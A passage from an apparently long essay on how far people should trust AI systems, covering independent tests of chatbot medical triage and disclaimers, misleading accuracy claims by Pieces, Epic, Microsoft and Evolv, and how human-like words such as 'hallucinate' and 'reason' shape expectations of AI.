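ChatGPT Health also displays a banner with a crisis line when someone seems at risk of suicide. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal blood results. It appeared for only four of 14 versions of such cases, and less reliably for patients who had a method in mind than for one who did not. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that people can't learn when to rely on a system if they can't predict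 its behaviour.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) puts ChatGPT Health's users at about 40 million a day, but that is probably the figure for health questions across all of ChatGPT. At the time, OpenAI was opening the new product to a small group from a waiting list. It didn't start the general US release until July, which it announced in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

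### The same cases in a different format

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, suspected that the 52 per cent had a lot to do with the test. The Mount Sinai prompt required a single letter from A to D and told the software not to ask questions, whereas real users get paragraphs and can reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the published cases through six general models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and changed the wording and the form of the answer separately. These are the shares of answers to the four emergency cases that scored as not urgent enough:

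| | Answer as a letter | Answer in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Reworded as a patient might write | 21% | 50% |

Prose looks much worse, but every prose answer that failed in the patients' wording told the patient to see a doctor soon, typically the same day. The scale has no level for "today", so the judges had to put this advice under "24 to 48 hours". For the diabetic patient without test results, the models typically said to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. A doctor who audited a sample of the answers thought same-day care was right for the disputed cases and rated 20 of 23 answers as safe.

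Requiring a chatbot to answer with a letter can also cause failures. In a separate test with a similar asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 of its prose answers but in none of its 25 letter answers.

The 52 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails people in an emergency. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, and one auditor's disagreement with three Mount Sinai physicians about asthma doesn't settle who is right. Most of this criticism doesn't apply to the finding about the crisis banner, since nobody had to translate the banner into a letter.

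The two groups disagree about how real users would fare. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect worse results, because people under-report their symptoms. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that people can answer follow-up questions, and that 60 per cent of the prose answers gave advice that depended on something the patient could check or report. However, only 37 per cent of the 2026 models' prose answers asked the patient a direct question. The Oxford trial also supports Ramaswamy and colleagues' view, since its participants could hold a conversation and still did badly, although the models were older.

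### Tests and claims since the summer

In June 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant available to free users and announced improvements in the areas the critics had tested. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), the model is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care, asking for context and explaining uncertainty. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the model's answers scored higher than physicians' written answers and incorrect health statements fell by 71 per cent over two months. The announcement is the closest OpenAI has come to replying to the critics, and it presents a new model without disputing the results for the old one.

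Shortly afterwards, between 1 and 15 July, Xiao, Liao and colleagues ran an independent test, putting 150 questions about breathing and lung disease to three chatbots through the chatbots' ordinary websites (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). The chatbots answered in prose, and respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. The grading scale included a level for same-day care.

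| Model, July 2026 | Acceptable answers | Major safety errors | High-risk questions given too little urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88% | 3% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 6% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 74% | 10% | 22% |

ChatGPT-5.5's 8 per cent is four of 50 high-risk questions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 19 per cent. The large difference between this result and 52 per cent doesn't measure progress, because Xiao and colleagues used different cases and a different scale. They also excluded any question too incomplete to support a clinical judgement, which is sensible for fair marking but leaves out the kind of message that caused so much trouble in the Oxford trial.

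For models released since then, there seem to be only the developers' own claims. In November OpenAI launched agents based on GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT for Healthcare, and the headline of Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, included "99% Clinical Safety Benchmarks". But that product is for clinicians, who can recognise some bad answers, so even an accurate score wouldn't apply to a patient alone at home.

### Descriptions and disclaimers

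OpenAI's launch text for ChatGPT Health calls the product "support that people can trust". It also states that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and supports doctors without replacing them. This warning is easy to find in the body of the announcement, unlike some of Tesla's warnings, but the two statements are hard to reconcile in practice. OpenAI worked with physicians on how urgently the model should encourage people to see a clinician. If someone with chest pain asks how urgently they need care and gets an answer, they have received triage, whatever the product's intended use. Nobody has tested whether either statement changes what users do.

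Disclaimers in the answer itself are more likely to reach the user, but they have nearly disappeared. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from five companies 500 common medical questions, three times each, in early 2025. They counted statements that the model is not a medical professional or can't give medical advice.

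| Year of model's release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-3.5 Turbo only) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

Among the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them in 1.8 per cent of answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2.1 per cent. Across all years, disclaimers appeared in 12.6 per cent of answers about mental health, but in 4.8 per cent of answers about emergencies and 2.5 per cent of answers about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can do harm quickly.

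Sharma and colleagues deliberately left advice to see a doctor out of their count of disclaimers, so the decline doesn't show that models stopped giving that advice. They measured the decline from a single model, and they used developer interfaces, which lack any notice that a consumer website might display. Their figure for medical images is harder to accept. They report that disclaimers fell to 1.05 per cent of answers in 2025, but Gemini 2.0 Flash alone added them to 26 to 69 per cent of its answers, depending on the type of image, and a simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10 per cent. The decline in answers to written questions is still clear, at least up to early 2025.

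It is less clear how much protection users have lost. A disclaimer on every answer can't help them tell good answers from bad ones, because any effect it has is to lower trust in both. The conditional advice that Fraile Navarro and colleagues found is more useful, because a patient told to "go now if the tightness returns within four hours" knows when to stop relying on the first answer. Xiao and colleagues note that a disclaimer doesn't make an answer safe if the main recommendation is wrong.

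Asking a chatbot how sure it is doesn't help much. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers had each chatbot attach a confidence rating to its advice. Nearly 96 per cent of the ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies whose urgency the chatbots underestimated.

### When no doctor is available

Business Standard's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health, but it won't diagnose or treat you* reports that many people ask ChatGPT health questions late at night, when clinics are closed. They would otherwise use a search engine or their own judgement, so those are more relevant comparisons for them than a good doctor. The Oxford trial showed that people relying on those alternatives, like people using chatbots, choose the right course of action less than half the time. The Mount Sinai researchers don't want people to abandon these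 tools, but they advise anyone with symptoms like chest pain or shortness of breath to seek care directly.

Whether a chatbot helps such people in an emergency depends on what they would have done without it. If everyone followed its advice, a chatbot that recommended the right level of care in 84 of every 100 emergencies, as ChatGPT-5.5 did with the high-risk lung questions, would save lives as long as fewer than 84 of those people would have sought emergency care anyway. One that did so in only 48, the rate for ChatGPT Health's two hard scenarios, would do harm if more than 48 would have sought it anyway. The best current models would therefore probably do some good when given complete descriptions. Of these studies, only the Oxford trial measured the benefit for ordinary users. It found none, but the models it tested are now two years old.

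This argument is also weaker for an asthma patient who was about to call an ambulance but asks the chatbot first, because the patient already had a good plan and trusting worse advice can only leave them worse off.

### Accuracy has risen, but trust may have too

The models have almost certainly become more reliable at answering complete written questions. Physicians doubted 44 per cent of GPT-3's answers, and in July 2026 specialists found 88 per cent of ChatGPT-5.5's acceptable, though the questions and standards differed. If public trust had stayed at the level Shekar and colleagues measured, the gap between trust and reliability would have narrowed. But nobody has repeated their ratings with newer models, and trust may have risen too, since people now see fewer mistakes and almost no disclaimers.

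People will also form their trust mostly on easy questions. In the July test, the three chatbots together recommended too little urgency in 15 per cent of answers to high-risk questions and 6 per cent of answers to the rest. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because advice to stay at home can't be too relaxed when staying at home is correct. Still, a user who has found the chatbot dependable over months of questions about coughs and inhalers then trusts it with a high-risk question, where it is least accurate. Higher average accuracy strengthens that trust without necessarily closing the gap between high-risk questions and the rest.

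Better medical knowledge also does little to prevent information from being lost between user and model, a problem some developers have started to work on. In *SymptomAI* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a symptom checker, some instructed to draw out more detail with follow-up questions. Clinicians then judged the software's lists of possible diagnoses. This design can show whether asking questions recovers the facts that users leave out, but even with a correct list, the user must still pick the right item and act on it. A repeat of the Oxford trial with current models, in which participants also said how sure they were of each answer, would measure trust and reliability in the same people.

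## Vendors' accuracy claims and what independent tests found

A hospital or school district that buys an AI system may sign a contract for several years, and the nurses or guards who will use the system often have no part in the decision. Many buyers don't test the product first, so they depend on what the seller tells them. An accuracy figure can mislead them as badly as a name like "Full Self-Driving", and it looks more trustworthy because it seems to come from a measurement.

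Pieces Technologies advertised an error rate without making clear what it counted as an error. Epic Systems published figures for a sepsis alarm, but the figures didn't hold for patients at many other hospitals. Microsoft compared its diagnostic software with doctors who weren't allowed their usual help. Evolv told schools that its scanners would detect all weapons, but US regulators said it lacked adequate support for the claim.

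### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a language-model system that drafts summaries of patients' conditions and treatment for staff. According to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024), the company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. "Hallucination" is the usual term for a language model's false output. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement. If the advertised rate is correct and is per summary, at most about 54 of those summaries contained a severe hallucination.

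A year earlier, in a press release about its first million summaries, Pieces Technologies (2023) put its severe hallucination rate below 0.1 per cent, which it also wrote as "<.001". Its later advertising gave a "critical" rate of less than 0.001 per cent, a hundredth of the earlier figure. A hospital comparing "<.001" with the later figure could easily miss the percent sign, which changes the rate from one error in 1,000 to one in 100,000. The rate may have fallen that far, since Pieces said in 2023 that it was improving rapidly, but the company could also have lowered the figure by counting fewer errors as severe.

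Pieces told The HIPAA Journal, for *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, that it based its error rates on an independently developed system for classifying errors by severity, and that the industry has no common system. It makes sense to treat a wrong drug dose differently from a wrong room number, but a buyer still needs to know which errors count as severe, who classified them, and whether the count includes errors that people corrected before the summary reached the ward. Pieces credited its low rate partly to "human-in-the-loop supervision", so the figure may reflect the combined performance of the software and the people checking it.

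A pilot of a different tool at Stanford illustrates how much the definition matters. MacKenzie's *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* reports that feedback on 100 AI-drafted hospital summaries identified omissions in 25 per cent, inaccuracies in 20 per cent and hallucinations in 2 per cent. A physician thought one summary was likely to cause moderate harm, but independent reviewers judged that it posed no risk. A seller could honestly advertise a hallucination rate of 2 per cent or a severe error rate of zero for these summaries, but a nurse would want to know that a quarter of them left something out.

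Very low rates are also hard to measure. If reviewers find no severe errors in *n* summaries, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries against patients' records and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one full-time reviewer. Pieces may have had a faster way of finding errors, but then the accuracy of its figure depends on how well that method detects them. If it counted only the errors that clinicians report, the rate would look very low at a hospital where nobody checks the summaries.

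The Texas attorney general's office found Pieces' metrics "likely inaccurate" and said they may have deceived hospitals. At least four hospitals were sending the company live patient data. The office's announcement gave no corrected rate, so the public can't tell how far off the figure was. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. It also said the announcement misrepresented the agreement, which according to Pieces did not mention the safety of its products.

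The settlement, announced in September 2024, carried no fine. For five years Pieces must define any accuracy metric it advertises and explain the calculation, though the company says it can ask the attorney general to end the agreement after one year. A hospital that knows what "severe" means can check a sample of summaries itself. Pieces must also tell customers what its products are for, their known limitations and which kinds of misuse make errors more likely. It also agreed to ensure that hospital staff understand how far they should rely on its products, which is close to a legal duty to promote calibrated trust. Dallas Innovates' *Dallas' Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches 'SmarterNotes' Clinical AI Solution* reports that another company has since bought Pieces and used its technology in a new product.

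### Epic's sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often have trouble recognising sepsis early. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use record software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high enough.

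Epic reported an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospitals.

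An AUC doesn't tell a nurse how likely it is that an alarm is correct, but the study's counts do. It covered 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552, or 6.6 per cent, involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, so it caught 843. That is a sensitivity of 33 per cent. The other 6,128 alerts were false alarms among 35,903 stays without sepsis, which gives a specificity of 83 per cent. With *p* for the share of stays with sepsis,

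positive predictive value = (*p* × sensitivity) ÷ [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)],

which comes to 0.022 ÷ (0.022 + 0.159), or about 12 per cent. In every 1,000 stays, 66 patients had sepsis. The model gave 22 true alarms and 159 false ones, and missed 44 patients.

The lack of an alert was only weak evidence that a patient did not have sepsis. The risk of sepsis was 6.6 per cent overall and 5.4 per cent when the model never raised an alert (1,709 of 31,484 stays). One could truthfully say that the model's all-clears were right almost 95 per cent of the time, but a doctor who assumed that nobody had sepsis would have been right 93 per cent of the time. A nurse who felt reassured by the lack of an alert would have been overtrusting the model.

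Many of the correct alerts were also of little use, because doctors were already treating the patient. Only 183 of the patients the model correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time, which is one such patient for every 38 alerts.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A hospital can choose a higher threshold, which gives fewer alarms and makes a larger share of them correct. Aquino reports that Epic's own figures gave a positive predictive value of 16 per cent at a low threshold and 50 per cent at a high one. About five in six alarms at the low threshold were therefore false, which few buyers would have guessed from an AUC of 0.8. A higher threshold also misses more patients with sepsis, and at Michigan the model was already missing two-thirds of them.

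### Other patients and another definition

Epic's figures for its sepsis model came from three sites, so hospitals with different patients could not assume they would get the same results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the model, covering 922,754 patients or stays, and found an average AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

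The patients were only part of the problem, and in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, mainly blames how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the patient's score. When the hospital later bills for sepsis, the model appears to have made a correct prediction, although the doctor already suspected sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues used a definition closer to the official one and removed the scores of patients whom the model flagged only after a clinician had acted.

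Singh said that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis, and did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. The company's figure could be correct as a measure of how well the model agreed with doctors who already suspected sepsis. But hospitals wanted the model to find patients those doctors had missed, and for that purpose the figure was badly misleading.

The tested version was a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient and converts the total into a risk. It was fitted with a penalty that discourages large weights. It wasn't a neural network or a language model, so its 63 per cent doesn't show how accurate those are. The arithmetic of rare conditions still applies to them, because it depends only on the counts of right and wrong alarms. The risk of testing a model against a record that doctors' own suspicions have shaped also applies.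 A regression is simple enough for an outsider to read, so Epic's secrecy about its formula, more than the model's complexity, made it hard for hospitals to spot the antibiotic problem.

### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had adjusted it in this way. They found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, which this time supported Epic's reported range of 0.83 to 0.86.

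The new version beat the old one at every site and on every measure, but most of its alarms were false, even with a good AUC. The table gives approximate numbers per 1,000 patients, calculated from the reported rates. The researchers set the new version's threshold at each site so that it caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases they counted.

| Version and site | AUC | Sepsis cases | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that were correct |
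|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, Michigan | 0.63 | 66 | 22 | 44 | 159 | 12% |
| New, Michigan | 0.82 | 41 | 25 | 16 | 163 | 13% |
| New, Oregon | 0.85 | 64 | 38 | 26 | 110 | 26% |
| New, Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 35 | 21 | 14 | 62 | 25% |
| New, MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 18 | 11 | 7 | 43 | 20% |

The two Michigan rows use different definitions of sepsis, so they can be compared only roughly. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than Oregon's, because sepsis was much rarer among MetroHealth's patients. A hospital that chooses a product for its high AUC could therefore wrongly expect a larger share of its alarms to be correct.

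The 60 per cent figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count isn't back yet, and the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan these were 30 per cent of all sepsis cases, so staff there have good reason not to take the lack of an alert in the first hour as reassurance. Including these patients lowers the share of cases the model caught from 60 to about 42 per cent.

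The figures also depend on whether researchers count patients or predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, where the new version was running without the local adjustment or any alerts to staff. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86, with 6 false alerts for every true one. When they assessed, hour by hour, whether a score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

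Counting patients gives a higher score partly because patients without sepsis went home sooner. Half of them left within five hours, while the typical patient with sepsis stayed for almost a week, so they had less time to set off a false alarm. Counting patients also discards early false alarms for people who develop sepsis days later. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences, but it depends on the eight-hour window that the researchers chose. Wong, Currey and colleagues also counted predictions and got AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for the next four hours, perhaps because their hospitals had adjusted the model. Both 0.86 and 0.62 are correct for the same software on the same patients in Boston, but a brochure would probably give only one of these figures.

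### Microsoft's "medical superintelligence"

*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 30 June 2025) announced that Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator had correctly diagnosed up to 85 per cent of a set of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a rate it described as "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians". Unlike the rate that Pieces advertised, this score is easy to understand. It is also believable, because language models have done very well on complete written cases in other studies, but the comparison with doctors is misleading.

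Microsoft's test of its diagnostic system used 304 cases and 21 doctors, who got 19.9 per cent right. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the doctors were all generalists from the United States and Britain, and Microsoft barred them from using search engines, textbooks, AI, colleagues or specialists. The ban on search engines is defensible, since a journal had published the cases and a doctor might have found the answers online. But a generalist with a baffling patient would normally call a specialist. Microsoft's system simulates a panel of physicians, as Mikhail explains in *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases* (2025), so it had, in effect, the help from colleagues that the doctors were denied.

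Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, make the same objection to the restrictions and add that 21 doctors are too few for broad conclusions. The objection about numbers is weaker, because a gap of 65 points is far too large to be a fluke, and a thousand generalists under the same restrictions would probably have done badly too. The test did not show how well the doctors would have done with their usual resources or with the software.

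The choice of cases matters just as much. The journal prints cases that are unusual enough to teach other doctors something. A 20 per cent score on them doesn't mean that generalists misdiagnose four in five of their patients, most of whom have something common or nothing serious. Such cases also rarely test whether a system will wrongly diagnose a rare disease in somebody with a cold. Finding out whether the software helps ordinary patients requires a trial in which doctors work as usual, with or without it, like the Swedish mammogram screening trial.

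King and Nori named the journal and the comparison group in their opening lines. But they promised superintelligence in the title, and according to the headline of Mikhail's article, the tool could diagnose complex cases "four times more accurately than doctors". Outperforming "doctors" is a much bigger claim than outperforming 21 generalists working without books or colleagues, and a hospital manager or a worried patient is likely to remember the bigger claim.

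### A scanner for "all weapons"

According to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Evolv's Express scanners use low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects people carry through them. Schools, hospitals and stadiums use the scanners. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, says Evolv claimed the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless things in people's pockets and bags. Evolv also said they were faster and more accurate than metal detectors, and would cut labour costs by 70 per cent.

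In October 2022 a student carried a seven-inch knife through an Evolv scanner at a school in New York and then stabbed another student with it. One missed knife disproves a claim that the scanner detects all weapons, and no feasible test could have proved that claim. If a scanner caught all 300 different weapons that testers carried through it, they could conclude only that it probably misses fewer than 1 in 100.

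Gizmodo reports that the school raised the scanner's sensitivity after the stabbing, which doubled the false alarm rate to 50 per cent. That figure is presumably the share of people who set off the alarm, because if it were the share of alarms that were false, every second alarm would have found a weapon. In a school of 1,000 students, guards would have to search about 500 people every morning instead of 250. On a day when one student had a knife, at most one alarm in 500 would be correct. Guards who have searched hundreds of laptops and water bottles that week are unlikely to search the next bag very carefully, so the higher setting may protect students less than it appears to.

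Evolv advertised both a high detection rate and few false alarms, but schools have to trade one for the other. The company also advised schools to add conveyor belts, which contradicts its claims about saving labour, according to Government Technology.

The FTC sued Evolv on 26 November 2024 and, on the same day, asked a federal court to enter an order that Evolv had already signed (*Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, 2024). According to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*, the order requires Evolv to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, and bans false claims about how well its scanners detect weapons, how often they give false alarms and how they compare with metal detectors.

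According to PYMNTS's *FTC: Evolv Oversold Abilities of AI-Powered Weapon Detector*, Evolv replied that the FTC's concern was with how the company had marketed the product. This is a fair description, because the agency accused Evolv of false and unsubstantiated claims, and a claim can lack support without being false. The case did not establish whether Evolv's scanners miss more knives than metal detectors do. But Evolv used its marketing to tell schools how many guards they would need and whether anybody still had to look in bags, so the problems went beyond wording.

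### What enforcement can reach

The Evolv case is part of Operation AI Comply, the FTC's campaign against deceptive AI marketing, according to Inside Global Tech. A week later, the agency announced a case against IntelliVision, which makes facial recognition software. The company had claimed that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and no racial or gender bias. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked evidence for these claims, and the company agreed to an order, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Continues Efforts Against Deceptive AI Practices*. As with the rules on vehicle names, a regulator can act on such claims without linking them to an injury.

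That approach works well against a seller who has no evidence. It is harder to use against Epic and Microsoft, because each had run a test and reported the result. Epic's critics said that its analysis wasn't wrong, and Microsoft's "four times" is a correct ratio of two measured scores. A rule against false statements does little about a true figure that doesn't measure what the buyer needs to know. The disclosure terms that Texas imposed on Pieces would probably help more in such cases, because they would make a seller explain how it arrived at the number, though somebody at the hospital would still have to read the explanation and notice what is missing.

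### Misled buyers and overreliant staff

It is hard to show that the claims misled buyers. The Texas attorney general said only that Pieces "may have" deceived hospitals. About a week before the settlement became public, Pieces announced $25 million in new funding from investors including two health systems. The health systems may have believed the advertised rate, or liked the software after seeing it in use.

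Some customers bought or kept products despite public reasons to doubt the vendors' claims. Baltimore's public schools signed a four-year, $5.46 million contract with Evolv while the FTC was investigating its marketing, according to Government Technology. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Hospitals already had the model in their record software, and federal agencies judge them on sepsis, so they had reasons to keep it that had little to do with its AUC and that a corrected figure wouldn't change.

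The evidence that staff relied too much on these products is weaker still. In Pieces' 2023 press release, a chief medical officer at Houston Methodist Sugar Land cited the low percentage of edits clinicians made to the summaries as a sign of their quality. But clinicians would also make few edits if they had stopped checking the summaries. Researchers could test this by planting errors in some summaries, as they did in the trial with physicians in Pakistan, and counting how many the staff corrected.

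The sepsis alarm's false alerts make undertrust more likely. A nurse who finds that seven of every eight alarms are wrong will probably start ignoring them, regardless of what Epic claimed in its information sheet. Staff could also rely too much on the absence of an alarm, but the validation studies measured the model's scores, not how staff reacted when no alarm sounded.

At the New York school, the guards had no alarm to respond to. They might have searched the student's bag anyway, but a school that buys a scanner so that students can walk straight through has in effect told its guards not to search them. The overreliance was probably the school's, and would have been the same even if every guard had privately doubted the scanner. Evolv's promise to cut labour costs by 70 per cent could have a similar effect. A school that dismisses guards because it believes the figure has fewer people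 to notice what the scanner misses, much as Uber had only one person in its test car after cutting the crew from two.

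## Human-like words for models and their effect on trust

When Pieces Technologies advertised a "severe hallucination rate", it used a word for a human experience to describe software errors. Criticism of this habit dates back at least to McDermott (1976), who objected in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* to AI researchers giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. McDermott called these names "wishful mnemonics" because they are meant to remind programmers what the code does, but instead describe what the programmers hope it does.

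A researcher might write a routine that compares the words of a sentence with stored patterns, name it UNDERSTAND, and report that UNDERSTAND worked on a few test sentences. Readers would then credit the program with understanding, although they have evidence only of pattern matching. McDermott thought such a researcher "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". His remedy was to call the routine G0034 and then try to convince people that it performs some part of understanding. According to Ireson-Paine, who later recommended McDermott's paper to programmers, McDermott admitted to making the same kinds of mistake.

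Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, finds wishful mnemonics, terms that credit programs with human abilities, throughout modern AI. For example, an IBM executive said the company's Watson system could "read all of the health-care texts in the world in seconds". Researchers also name tests after the skills they hope to measure. When programs outscored people on tests of "reading comprehension", a news outlet ran a headline saying that computers were getting better than humans at reading. However, programs can score well on many such tests by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions.

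### What four common words suggest

For people who supervise a system, the main danger of human-like words is that they give the wrong idea of when it will fail. People know roughly when another person's eyesight or memory is likely to fail, and they may expect software to fail in the same situations.

"Learns" refers to training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to reduce its errors on a set of examples. A doctor who has learned to recognise sepsis in one hospital can generally recognise it in the next, so a buyer may expect the same of a model. Mitchell doubted in 2021 that models could carry what they had learned into new settings. General-purpose models have since become much better at this, but a narrow medical model may still fail on patients unlike those in its training examples. The word also suggests that a model keeps learning while in use. A driver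 who corrects a car at the same junction every morning may think it is learning the route, when it will normally repeat the error until the maker updates the software.

When software "sees" something, it has usually turned the pixels of an image into scores for what might be there and where. A person who sees a pedestrian knows a second later that it is the same pedestrian, and stops. Uber's test car kept treating Elaine Herzberg as a new object, and the Tesla at Key Largo did not brake for the Tahoe it had detected. Both cars could fairly be said to have "seen" what they hit, and a passenger told this beforehand would have expected them to stop.

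A language model is said to "reason" when it generates a long intermediate text before its answer. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in their review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, that this text is not necessarily a faithful account of how the model reached the answer. Readers may take it as one, and conclude that an answer is sound if the steps look sound. The review also describes a proposal by Kambhampati and colleagues to call the steps "intermediate computations", because "reasoning" gives even experts false confidence in what a model can do.

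The dispute over "hallucinates" is livelier. A language model generates true and false sentences by the same process, whereas a person who hallucinates has usually lost a normal grip on reality for a time. The word may therefore suggest that errors are occasional episodes in a system that otherwise knows the facts. Freire and colleagues review three alternatives:

- Mills and Angell prefer "mirage", because the illusion is the user's.
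- Smith and colleagues prefer "confabulation".
- Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer "bullshit", meaning talk produced without concern for whether it is true.

"Bullshit" is a poor guide to how often a model is wrong, since developers work hard to make models accurate, and "confabulation", like "hallucination", describes something that happens to people. Neither word covers omissions, which were far more common than hallucinations in Stanford's pilot of hospital summaries. A more fitting word wouldn't necessarily make people check a model's output more carefully.

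The term "AI" may also mislead. Bender (2026) argues that applying it to protein folding, chess and translation creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly, when each uses a separate, purpose-built system. This is less true now that one language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions, but it still applies to buyers comparing different products. Someone impressed by a chatbot may therefore put more trust in a hospital's "AI" alarm, even if the alarm is a simple regression, like Epic's first sepsis model.

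### When the words are fair

Human-like words can be useful shorthand. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose argument Freire and colleagues summarise, recommends treating some systems as if they had beliefs and goals, because this predicts what they will do. A chess program's next move is much easier to predict by supposing that it "wants" to protect its queen than by tracing its code. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and people can take it without believing that the program really wants anything.

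Some current models may also merit stronger words than their critics allow. Li and colleagues trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and altering this representation changed its behaviour. Freire and colleagues reply that such representations don't prove understanding in the human sense, and they cite studies in which models reasoned less robustly than people. However, findings about how well models reason go out of date quickly. If "reasoning" just means working through steps to solve a hard problem, the best models now do a great deal of it. McDermott also considered a name guilty only "until proven innocent", so a developer can justify a stronger word by showing that a system performs well across many different cases.

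The weakness of this defence is that the intentional stance works best when the system is working well. Assuming that a chess program wants to win lets people predict its good moves but not its blunders, which a supervisor has to catch. Mitchell adds that experts may know they are using shorthand while the public doesn't, and that the shorthand can shape how the experts themselves think.

Technical language isn't obviously better than human-like language. A driver who hears that a car "assigns probabilities to object categories" still doesn't know that it might not brake for a parked truck. The most useful description would be "this car may not brake for stopped vehicles", which is neither human-like nor technical. Freire and colleagues take a similar position. They accept human-like terms whose scope is explicit, and ask for descriptions of specific capabilities that a system has demonstrated.

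### Changing only the words

Experiments are needed to determine whether human-like words lead people to trust a system too much, but many discussions confuse three things: the words people use to describe a system, such as an advertisement's claim that it "understands" your symptoms; human-like design, such as a name, a face or a voice; and the system's own speech, such as "I think you should rest." *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) separates the first from the other two, because journalists and politicians as well as manufacturers choose the words in a description.

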